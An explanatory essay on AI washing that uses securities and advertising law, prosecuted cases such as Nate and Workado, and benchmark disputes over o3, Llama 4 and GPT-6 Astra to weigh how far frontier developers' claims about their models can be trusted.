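# What AI washing implies for trusting developers' claims about frontier models

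## What AI washing is and what frontier developers claim

AI washing is making false or misleading statements about a company's or product's use of AI, or about what its AI can do. The term dates back to at least July 2017, when the technology advisory firm Gartner (2017) compared vendors who label their software as AI too freely to companies that engage in greenwashing, which is exaggerating how environmentally friendly their products are. Newspapers have since also used the term for employers who blame layoffs on AI, which is a separate matter.

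The crudest form of AI washing is selling human work as the work of a machine. Engineer.ai raised nearly $30 million to automate app design while, according to Axios' *The dangers of "AI washing"* (2019), human developers overseas were secretly making the apps. Prosecutors later brought a similar charge against the founder of Nate, a shopping app. A company can also misdescribe an AI system that works, and disputes are increasingly of this kind. Weiner (2026), in *Inflated AI claims are under fire*, cites a count of 51 AI-related securities class actions in the United States over five years, most of them alleging overstated capability. He writes that in many of these disputes, investors now argue about whether the AI does much for the business rather than whether it exists.

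Frontier developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the current limit of capability (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them), plainly have AI. Outsiders have to judge how capable, dangerous or safe the models are, and for much of this the developer is the main or only source of evidence. The record of AI washing is relevant because it shows how companies selling AI have talked when money depended on their being believed, but it is a poor guide to how often they mislead. Pao, Waxman and Piroli (2026) point out in *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* that plaintiffs' lawyers look for gaps between statements and performance when share prices fall, so the lawsuits are a sample of claims that had already gone wrong.

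### Three legal ideas

American securities law prohibits a misstatement to investors only if it is material. Under the Ninth Circuit's *18.3 Securities—Misrepresentations or Omissions—Materiality*, a model instruction for juries in the western states, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in deciding whether to buy or sell. A company can also mislead investors by omitting a fact that would have significantly changed the overall information available to them. For example, it could report a true test score without disclosing how many attempts the model had at each question.

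The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, has a similar test for consumers: a claim is material if it is likely to affect what they buy. The FTC (1983) presumes that any express claim is material, because a business is unlikely to advertise something it thinks buyers don't care about.

Investors who sue for fraud generally also have to show a guilty state of mind, which lawyers call scienter. This is hard to do. In December 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit over Tesla's self-driving claims. Pao and colleagues report that one reason was Tesla's warnings to investors that the technology was highly complex and constantly evolving, which weakened any inference that the company had missed its timelines through fraud. Stricter rules govern what a company writes in a share prospectus.

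The FTC (1984) also requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for any objective claim before they publish it, and a company that advertises that "tests prove" something must have tests that prove it. Where the advertisement mentions no particular level of support, the agency weighs factors such as the consequences if the claim is false, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field would think reasonable. A recent example is Workado, which promoted its tool for detecting AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, which the company settled, independent testing found the tool 53 percent accurate on general-purpose content. The duty to have evidence doesn't include a duty to publish it. Under the 1984 policy, the FTC asks companies for their evidence in nonpublic requests, so readers of an advertisement may never see it.

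Puffery is praise too vague to be false. Tushnet (2019), in *On Puffery*, quotes a federal appeals court that recognised two forms: a boast no reasonable buyer would rely on, and a claim of superiority so general that it amounts to opinion. She objects that courts have no evidence that consumers ignore such talk. In 2023, a judge ruled that a lending company's description of its AI as "magical" was puffery, but let the suit go ahead on the claim that the model could approve more loans at lower rates than traditional systems, because that claim could be verified (Mealey's *Judge Statements That AI Lending Platform Is Magical Were Optimistic Puffery*, 2023).

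In a case about Cruise, General Motors' self-driving unit, the court dismissed claims over the words "fully driverless" but allowed claims over "Level 4 autonomy", an engineering term for much the same thing. Pao and colleagues conclude that technical language carries more legal risk than plain English. But Law360's *3 Trends From AI-Related Securities Class Action Dismissals* (2025) attributes part of the result to the companies' disclosures. They had explained that "driverless" meant only that no safety driver sat in the car, and had disclosed that they used remote operators.

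Company lawyers have reason to prefer soft wording. GitLab, a software firm, won a dismissal in 2025 partly because it had prefaced its statements about AI with "we believe" and "we think", and Pao and colleagues expect companies to move towards broader and less precise descriptions. But Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) describes a Delaware ruling under which a company may be liable for fraud if it seeks investment by presenting its AI as a functioning product when it is not one. A dismissal does not show that a statement was true, because it often means only that the statement was too vague to test or that the plaintiffs lacked specific facts.

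### Six kinds of claim

Frontier developers make claims of very different sorts, and it helps to sort them by what an outsider could do to find them false.

- A score on a model that outsiders can use. OpenAI claimed "human-level performance" on graduate exams for GPT-4, which it sold to the public. Anyone with access can set the model an exam and mark the answers.
- A score on an unreleased model or a private test. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Mathematicians could read the proofs, but they could not run the model.
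- A result from the company's internal work. Google's chief executive told investors in October 2024 that AI was generating more than a quarter of the company's new code. Checking this would take access to Google's records and an agreed way of counting.
- A claim that a model is dangerous. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared misuse. It released that version in November of the same year.
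- A claim that a model is safe enough. In its system card for GPT-4o (the document in which a developer reports a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards at release), OpenAI rated the model's overall risk "medium", the highest rating at which its own rules then allowed release.
- A promise or forecast. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people.

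A single document often mixes several of these. A system card may contain scores that anyone can reproduce, results from private tests, and a judgement, based on both, that the model is safe to release. Forecasts can be partly checked before their date arrives, by examining whether the speaker had grounds for them. Gensler applied that standard to AI in *Office Hours with Gary Gensler* when he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator of financial markets. He said that claims about a company's prospects should have a reasonable basis, and that the company should tell investors what it is.

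### Who is listening

Companies can benefit from overstating capability to investors. In *Chair Gary Gensler on AI Washing*, Gensler said executives may think that talking about AI will raise their share price. An analyst at the research firm Forrester told Axios that start-up chiefs are tempted to use the AI label because they know it will bring funding. Weiner suggests that private equity firms may accept an ambitious story with less checking than usual because they have few deals to choose from.

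Customers reward overstatement too, though for a shorter time if they can see how well the product works. They also want products that will not embarrass or harm them, so developers have a reason to tell them that a model is safe. But a company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling buyers and investors that the model is powerful. General warnings about risk can also protect a company in court, as Tesla's did, so it has a reason to publish them whether or not it is worried.

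Whether a developer gains by overstating or understating a model's capabilities to regulators depends on the rule. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) note in *Validating Claims About AI* that the European Union's AI Act already uses benchmark performance (results on fixed sets of tasks) to classify the risk of models. A developer whose model is near the boundary between risk classes gains from a low score. So does one whose model is near a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which the developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. But a developer that would welcome rules its smaller competitors cannot afford to follow has an interest in making the whole technology sound dangerous while describing its own handling of it as safe.

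The incentives involving recruits and rivals are more a matter of inference. Researchers like to work where the best models are, and some choose an employer for its care about safety, so a company that is hiring gains by overstating both the quality of its models and its care about safety. A rival that thinks it is too far behind might give up, or it might spend more to catch up. A developer that fears it will spend more will hide a real lead.

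Because a public statement reaches all of these people at once, an executive who exaggerates a model's power to investors also gives regulators a reason to examine the model. This somewhat discourages exaggeration in public statements, but not in private briefings.

### How far a claim should move belief

A motive to exaggerate does not make a claim false, since a company with an excellent model would praise it as well. What matters is how much more probable the statement is if it is true than if it is false. This is the likelihood ratio, and it enters a short formula:

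posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the listener's odds that the claim is true before hearing the developer make it, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Suppose, for illustration, that the listener thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. Suppose also that the developer would make the claim 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is then 90/60, or 1.5, and the posterior odds are 1.5 to 1. A confident announcement would therefore raise the listener's belief only from 50% to 60%.

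Now suppose outsiders can easily check the claim, so the developer would make it only 10% of the time if it were false. The ratio is 90/10, or 9, and belief rises to 90%. This can happen without the developer becoming any more honest, because a false claim is now more likely to be exposed. A sceptic who began at 20% would end at about 27% in the first case and 69% in the second.

By the same formula, if a company would call its model "magical" whatever the model could do, the ratio is 1 and listeners should not change their estimate. Silence is also evidence. On the first set of figures, a developer makes no claim 10% of the time when the claim would be true and 40% of the time when it would be false, so silence should lower a 50% estimate to 20%. If the claim is easy to check, the estimate should fall to 10%. A developer with other reasons for keeping quiet, such as protecting a secret,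 would be silent more often even when the claim was true, so the estimate should fall less. Repeating a claim adds little, because a second statement from the same company based on the same test is not independent evidence.

Regulators' reasoning lends some support to the step from 60% to 10%. The FTC looks closely before it brings a deception case over an inexpensive, frequently purchased product that buyers can easily evaluate, because a seller who wants repeat business has little incentive to misrepresent it. An everyday chatbot subscription more or less fits that description, but a safety test on an unreleased model does not. Even when outsiders can check a claim, that may not be enough to deter a false one. Outsiders could and did test Workado's detector, yet according to the FTC the company had still advertised 98 percent accuracy. The second figure falls only if the developer expects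 somebody to run the check and expects a bad result to hurt it.

The arithmetic also needs a definite claim, and developers' claims tend to be broader than their tests. In a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Salaudeen and colleagues ask what exactly the company is claiming, what it actually tested, and why that test supports the claim. They separate what can be measured directly, such as accuracy on arithmetic problems, from abstractions such as intelligence, for which any test is at best a proxy.

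Their worked example is GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions that experts with doctorates answer correctly only 65% of the time. They find that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer specialised multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It gives weaker support to the claim that the model can answer graduate-level questions across specialised sciences, because the test omits fields such as medicine and engineering and has no open-ended questions. It gives very little support to the claim that the model has general graduate-level reasoning, which would require evidence from other sorts of reasoning, such as logical puzzles or philosophy, and a comparison with other established tests. They call this grading subjective, and some of its finer judgements could be disputed. But a reader can be nearly certain that a score is genuine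 and still have no good reason to believe the broader claim attached to it.

The brief covers only capability claims but states that its method extends to claims about risk. The third question is harder to answer for risk claims. When testers fail to get dangerous help from a model, they learn that they could not do it with the time and methods they had, but a developer that then calls the model safe is making a claim about everyone else who will try.

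## Nate and other prosecuted cases of AI washing

Nate sold a shopping app that was supposed to let users buy a product from a retailer's website by pressing one button. The app would pick the size, enter the billing and shipping details and confirm the order. Albert Saniger founded the company in 2018 and told investors that AI did this work. In April 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued him for fraud, and federal prosecutors in New York brought criminal charges. He has pleaded not guilty, so what follows is the government's account, which no jury has tested.

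The SEC's *Complaint* (2025) describes two rounds of fundraising. In the first, which ended in April 2020, two venture capital funds invested $4 million each. Saniger's slides described Nate as an assistant that could buy things online "without human intervention", and he told one fund that an average order took ten seconds. According to the SEC, Nate had no working AI model for the app at the time, and contract workers, mostly in the Philippines, placed the orders by hand.

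In February 2020 an employee of one fund asked Saniger how often a human had to step in. He replied that the success rate was 93% to 97%, and above 99% for the shoppers and sites Nate was targeting. The SEC says workers were completing virtually all orders manually. Even taken at face value, his figures were closer to a projection than to the current failure rate the fund had asked for, because they assumed a user base that represented "the entire world", which Nate did not have. They also left out failures such as declined cards and sold-out goods. The fund invested five weeks later.

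The second round closed in June 2021 and raised about $34 million, bringing the total to more than $42 million. Nate now claimed in its slides that its neural networks understood web pages and bought from them as a consumer would. The SEC alleges that an employee messaged Saniger that same month, confirming that the automation rate was "essentially zero". Saniger also sold one of the investors $3 million of his own shares in June.

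Investors tried the product before investing. The SEC alleges that Saniger made engineers stand by during demonstrations to make sure test purchases went through, and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers would handle those orders promptly. Ordinary shoppers got slower service. The Information, a news site that raised doubts about Nate in June 2022, reported that orders were sometimes placed hours after the customer had pressed the button. A shopper who timed an order may therefore have had better evidence about Nate than an investor who had seen a demonstration.

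Few people inside the company knew the figures either. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says that Saniger restricted access to a dashboard showing the automation rate, told people that the data was a trade secret, and used hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call center. In the autumn of 2021 he had engineers build bots, which he had earlier told investors Nate did not use. These were simple programs that could buy only from websites they had been trained on. Some later orders were therefore automated by bots rather than by the AI he had described.

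The Information, citing two people with direct knowledge of Nate, reported that workers had entered the data for a significant portion of the 2021 orders. This claim was more modest than the government's, but it was enough to stop the next round of fundraising. Nate shut down in January 2023, and its investors lost tens of millions of dollars.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel, in *The First Real Test*, describes the Nate case as the first about AI disclosures to head for trial rather than settlement. The criminal court set a September 2026 deadline for pretrial motions and a status conference for November 5. The SEC's civil suit has moved more slowly because the agency had to serve Saniger in Spain. His $250,000 bond allows him to live there, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025).

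### Delphia, Workado and GenesisAI

Most of the other cases ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the agencies were right. In March 2024 the SEC (2024) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had claimed from 2019 to 2023 that it fed its clients' data into AI that could predict which companies were about to succeed, but the SEC found that it did not have this technology. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor", which the SEC found false. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

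O'Melveny's *SEC Targets "AI Washing" in Charges Against Two Investment Advisers* (2024) calls the charges the first enforcement actions over AI washing. Another law firm's note, WilmerHale's *SEC Brings Two More "AI Washing" Enforcement Actions Against Investment Advisers* (2024), treats them as additions to an earlier settlement, so whether they were first depends on what one counts. Neither adviser needed to stage anything, because clients see their returns but not how the adviser picked the stocks.

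Workado did have a working AI product, the text detector that it advertised as 98 percent accurate and that scored 53 percent in the test the FTC cited. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) alleges that the underlying model worked well only on academic writing, while Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy. According to the complaint, as quoted in Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends*, Workado had neither built nor trained the model, and had never tested whether it would do as well on the kind of text its users submitted. On this account, the company advertised an accuracy figure for one kind of text as if it applied to all text.

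An FTC official compared the 53 percent figure to a coin toss, but according to the agency's own analysis, it is the tool's accuracy only on non-academic text written by AI. A detector that labelled every document as AI-written would score 100 percent on such a test. The figure therefore does not measure how often the tool mislabelled human writing as AI-written, the error a student or freelancer would worry about most.

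The FTC approved the final order on August 28, 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. The agency's proposed terms require Workado to keep its evidence for any accuracy claim and post a description of that evidence on its website within a day of making the claim. That goes further than the general rule, which lets advertisers keep their evidence private.

GenesisAI fits the label of AI washing only loosely, because the statements at issue concerned its business rather than the capabilities of any AI. It ran an online marketplace for AI models and, according to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 people. The company projected revenue of as much as $250 million by 2024 and claimed to have a waiting list of customers. The SEC alleges that the list did not exist, that the projections had no reasonable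 basis, and that the marketplace was never commercially viable. It accused the company and its founder only of negligence, meaning that they should have known better. They settled in August 2026 without admitting the allegations, and the founder agreed to pay about $109,000, subject to the court's approval.

Guilty pleas are rarer. Quinn Emanuel describes the case of Kubient, an advertising company that said its AI had prevented about 300% more advertising fraud than rival products. The SEC alleged that the software had analyzed no actual data. Kubient's former chief executive pleaded guilty in a related criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day. The Justice Department's announcement described the crime as an accounting fraud, so even this conviction may not establish what the AI could do.

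### Advertising decisions on Google and Microsoft

None of these companies was a frontier developer. The nearest equivalents for large developers come from the National Advertising Division (NAD), the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body. The NAD cannot fine companies, but it can refer them to the FTC if they won't cooperate, as it did with a seller of tooth whitener in 2024.

Google introduced its Gemini model in December 2023 with a video in which the model seemed to recognize drawings, interpret gestures and follow a sleight-of-hand trick. According to Kelley Drye's *Google Unlists Gemini Video After NAD Inquiry*, the video opened with a notice that Google had shortened the sequences. Google disclosed in a note lower down the page, visible only to viewers who clicked "more", that it had also reduced the delay before the model's answers. A linked blog post explained how Google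 made the video. The NAD asked whether the video accurately showed how, and how quickly, Gemini responded to voice and video.

According to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024), Google agreed in September 2024 to remove the standalone video from search results and to show it only alongside the blog post. The NAD then closed the inquiry without ruling on whether the video was misleading. Google's own explanation had allowed commentators to criticize the video. This distinguishes it from Nate's demonstrations and from a case that Quinn Emanuel cites as a forerunner, in which the truck maker Nikola filmed a prototype rolling down a slope as if it were driving.

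The National Advertising Division (NAD) decided the Microsoft case on the merits and found only some of the claims supported. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Microsoft Copilot Claims Supported* (2025) reports that Microsoft had reasonable support for its claims that Copilot, its AI assistant for office software, could summarize documents and draft new ones. Microsoft had also advertised that 67% of users said they were more productive after 6 weeks, 70% after 10 weeks and 75% after more than 10 weeks. The NAD accepted that the study behind these figures showed users felt more productive, but not that it showed they were more productive, and recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis. Microsoft disagreed with parts of the decision but said it would comply.

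According to Protzmann's *AI Washing and the Law*, a third large company, Apple, drew the NAD's attention by advertising some AI features as "Available Now" before it had released them. Customers could check that claim by looking for the features, whereas checking whether Copilot saves time takes a controlled study.

### What carries over to frontier developers

In nearly all of these cases the audience could see something real, but the claim concerned something else.

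| Case | What the audience could see | What the claim was about |
|---|---|---|
| Nate | Completed purchases | Whether software or people completed them |
| Delphia | Investment returns | Whether AI had chosen the investments |
| Workado | A verdict on each text | How often the verdicts were right |
| GenesisAI | A sales pitch and a website | Customer demand and future revenue |
| Gemini video | An edited film | How the model responded, and how fast |
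| Copilot | Users' sense of working faster | Whether they did work faster |

When a frontier developer reports that a model produced a result by itself, outsiders usually see only the result. They can't tell how much people helped, how many attempts failed, or whether staff picked the best answer. Nate's investors had the same difficulty, and using the app did not help them, because a demonstration can show that a task was done without showing who or what did it.

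AI developers can also cite trade secrecy, and they have good commercial reasons to keep their methods and internal figures private. A refusal to share them is therefore only weak evidence that a claim is false, but it leaves the listener with only the developer's word.

The most basic feature of the Nate and Delphia cases, that the claimed technology did not exist, does not carry over to frontier developers' released models. Anyone can open an account and question these models, and no call center could write pages of working code within seconds for millions of people at once. A company also can't keep a VIP list if it doesn't know which of its customers are testing the product. A claim that a released model can do a particular task is much safer to believe than what Saniger told his investors, because so many strangers can contradict it.

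That protection does not cover unreleased models or what the developer says about its own internal work. It also does little against errors like Workado's, where the product exists but the advertisement applies to every use a figure that may be right only for a narrow one. Workado and Copilot are better guides than Nate to claims about released frontier models, but with unreleased models and internal results, outsiders have to ask, as with Nate, whether things happened as the company describes.

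### Why prosecutions do not give a rate of false claims

We can't work out from enforcement records what share of AI companies' claims are false. The records include only the false claims that someone discovered and an agency decided to pursue. There are no public figures for how many false claims companies make or how many of those are discovered.

The number of prosecutions can't show how common false claims about AI are unless we also know what share of false claimants the agencies catch. Suppose that 1,000 companies make claims about their AI and that agencies bring ten cases. If the agencies catch half of all false claimants, 20 companies made false claims, or 2% of the total. If they catch one in fifty, 500 companies did, or half the total.

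Counts of lawsuits have the same defect. Quinn Emanuel cites figures from the consultancy Cornerstone Research showing 7 AI-related securities class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025. The increase may reflect a growing problem, but nobody counts how many statements companies made about AI in those years. If they made three times as many in 2025 as in 2023, the number of lawsuits per statement fell.

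The prosecuted cases are also unrepresentative in the type of deception they involve. Agencies tend to bring cases they can prove, and it is easier to prove that a company had no AI than that it exaggerated a good one. Nate left behind a dashboard and a message putting the automation rate at zero, whereas a developer that ran a fair test and then described the result too broadly leaves no such evidence. So the share of prosecuted companies that faked their AI is a poor guide to the share across the industry, where milder exaggeration could be far more common than it is in these cases.

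None of these cases involves a company understating what its AI could do. The SEC acts for investors and the FTC for consumers, and both groups mostly complain when a product is worse than promised. A developer that played down a dangerous capability to avoid regulation would not have harmed a buyer in the way these agencies usually look for, so the absence of such cases is not evidence that developers don't do it.

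Enforcement is also slow. More than five years passed between Saniger's answer about the automation rate and the charges against him, and the GenesisAI settlement covers statements that began in 2019. Frontier developers replace their models within months. Even if agencies eventually caught every false claim, today's record would mostly cover products no longer in use.

The NAD's routine monitoring comes a little closer to a fair sample because it doesn't depend on a company collapsing. In Microsoft's case, the NAD found some claims supported and others not. But its staff still choose what to examine, and a handful of decisions is too few to estimate how often claims are false. Estimating that would require someone to choose a set of claims before knowing which were false, then check every one. Outsiders can do this for test scores on released models.

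## o3, Llama 4 and GPT-6 Astra: scores that depended on test conditions

A model's benchmark score depends on which version of the model the tester ran, how long it could work on each question, what tools and memory it had, and which questions the test included. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own tests of AI models, reports that changing only the harness, the software around the model during a test, moved GPT-5's result on a set of programming tasks by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. A developer can therefore publish a genuine score that readers misunderstand because they assume different conditions. This happened with OpenAI's o3 in December 2024, Meta's Llama 4 in April 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

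### o3 on FrontierMath

OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on December 20, 2024, but did not release it until the following April. At the announcement, OpenAI said o3 had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of original mathematics problems built by Epoch AI, compared with 2.0% for the best earlier model (The Decoder, *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*). A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

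On April 18, 2025, two days after OpenAI released o3, Epoch published its own result, which TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* gives as about 10%. Both the model and the set of problems had changed since December, so the lower result doesn't prove that OpenAI had inflated the first figure.

Epoch had already found a similar gap for o3-mini, a smaller model, which scored 32% in OpenAI's test and 11% in Epoch's. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post about these scores, quotes Epoch's suggestion that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, allowed the model more computation per answer, or tested it on a different selection of problems. "We lack full insight into their methods," Epoch added. The same explanations could apply to o3. OpenAI's December chart had shown two results for o3, one of at most 10% and one above 25%, without explaining the difference. Epoch's figure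 for the released model is close to the lower one.

Testers can vary the conditions widely. Epoch now lets a model use up to a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on each problem and run short Python programs before it submits a single answer. The same model would probably score higher if a tester raised the token limit, or let it try each problem many times and submit its most frequent answer.

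Neither o3 figure was very exact. Both predate the new version of FrontierMath that Epoch released in June 2026 to address errors in 42% of the problems.

### o3 on ARC-AGI

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that publishes puzzle benchmarks designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, tested o3 for the December announcement. Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% on 100 private puzzles with 6 samples per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024. ARC Prize later estimated that the first run cost $26 per puzzle and the second $4,560. People had solved such puzzles for about $5 each. ARC Prize also disclosed that OpenAI had trained this o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training set, which contains puzzles of the same kind.

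After the April release, ARC Prize tested the public version of o3. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed that this model was different from the one ARC Prize had tested in December. OpenAI had tuned the public model for chat and other products, had not trained it directly on the puzzles, and did not offer customers as much computing as the December model had used.

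At the high reasoning setting, the public o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because the answers that came back first tended to be for easier puzzles. The fall in o3's score from December to April reflects both a different model and less computing, and these results don't show how much each contributed.

A customer who expected the December version of o3 would have been disappointed, because the released model scored lower. But the December scores were a better guide than the April ones to what AI would soon be able to do. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for that model, lists 98.5% on the same ARC-AGI benchmark and 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

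### OpenAI's access to the FrontierMath problems

OpenAI could also see most of FrontierMath before it tested o3. The first four versions of Epoch's paper on the benchmark did not mention OpenAI. The fifth, released on the day of the o3 announcement, thanked the company for its support. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, drew attention to this and added that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. Epoch had told them to keep the problems confidential and not even discuss them by email, so they had reason to think no AI company would see the problems.

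Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied under the post that Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing the funding until around the o3 launch, and that it should have negotiated harder. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch was still finalizing those 50, so they could not have been used to check the December score. Epoch's lead mathematician wrote at the time that Epoch had not yet verified the 25%, although he personally believed it.

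Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Commenters objected that outsiders couldn't check this. They also pointed out that a company can benefit from access to the problems without training on them, by testing each new version of a model on them and keeping the changes that raise the score.

The 25% score is some evidence against outright copying, since a model that had learned the solutions would probably have solved far more of the problems. It does not rule out the milder advantage the commenters described. The score was still evidence of progress, but weaker evidence than it seemed to readers who thought no developer had seen the test.

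### Llama 4 and private testing on LMArena

LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types in a request, reads answers from two models without knowing which models they are, and picks the better answer. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model that accounts for how strong its opponents were.

The LMArena votes for Llama 4 were real, but Meta had entered a different version from the one it released to the public in April 2025. Workado's accuracy figure had a similar flaw. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, recalls that Meta denied having artificially boosted its scores. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

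*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that LMArena had an undisclosed policy of letting a few companies, most notably Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon, test many versions of a model privately and choose which scores to publish. The researchers combined records of about two million votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in a single month before the Llama 4 release.

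Companies that test more models on LMArena also collect more of its users' requests and votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of this data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7%. When the researchers trained a model on increasing amounts of LMArena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A company with enough of this data could therefore climb the ranking by learning what LMArena's users like, without making its model better at much else. The experiment doesn't show that Google or OpenAI did this.

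Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on LMArena and competes with these companies. They say they began the study after noticing that LMArena showed one of Cohere's models to voters less often than proprietary rivals. They raised this with LMArena in November 2024. The next month LMArena published a policy committing it to show models at a consistent rate, but according to the paper the disparities continued. Cohere's commercial interest is a reason to read the paper's recommendations with some care, though it has little bearing on the count of Meta's private versions.

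The researchers accept that private testing has legitimate uses, such as trying out a model still in development. They want LMArena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three.

### Why the best of 27 scores is too high

Suppose that a company enters 27 versions of a model, all equally good, with a true rating of 1,300. LMArena collects a limited number of votes on each, so the measured ratings differ from 1,300 by chance. Suppose also that these errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, which means that about two-thirds of the ratings fall between 1,290 and 1,310. The company publishes only the highest. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, then:

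expected highest score = true level + c × standard deviation

The factor c depends only on the number of versions. It is 0 for one version, about 0.85 for three, 1.5 for ten and 2.0 for 27. The company can therefore expect to publish a rating of about 1,320, which is 20 points too high, even though every vote was honest. With a limit of three versions, the expected excess would fall to about 8.5 points. Collecting four times as many votes on each version would halve the standard deviation and therefore the excess.

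On the usual scale for such ratings, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of direct comparisons. This small difference in quality can still change the order of models whose ratings are close together.

The example is not an estimate of how much Meta gained, because Meta's 27 versions may have differed in quality. When versions differ, testing many and choosing the best is partly good product development, and the chosen version is better than most of the others. The public benefits only if the company releases that version. Publishing every score, as Singh and colleagues propose, would expose lucky results but would not stop a company from releasing a different model from the one voters judged.

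### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, the third benchmark in its series, in March 2026. A model plays simple turn-based games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions the model needed with the number people needed, rather than measuring the percentage of games completed. People can solve all the games, yet OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% by this measure on the public games.

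On September 3, 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize ran both tests itself on games it does not publish, so both are independent results.

The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface. It supplies all the information needed to play, but the model has to select what to record in the notes it carries forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features the developer designed for its model. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize can't read. It also condenses the earlier part of a conversation that grows too long, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

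OpenAI had argued for these two features five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its staff were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, scored only 7.8% on games that seemed easier than other things it could do. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. With reasoning retained and compaction switched on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

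ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored far higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The best Provider Adapter run also cost less, $18,817 against $26,098 for the best Standard run.

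The 99.9% is the best of six results, which average 98.3%. OpenAI states on its launch page that its scores are the highest achieved at any effort level. Reporting the best result makes little difference here because all six are so high, but it might explain why the draft OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%, ARC Prize's result at maximum effort.

### Which score matters

In its launch announcement, OpenAI claimed that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, meaning that the benchmark can barely measure further improvement. Its table listed Astra at 99.9%, Sol at 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%. In a footnote to Astra's score, OpenAI said it had used its own harness, which changed two settings "to better match real-world performance" and did not specifically target the benchmark. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW gives the like-for-like scores as 62.7%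 for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, which is still a large improvement.

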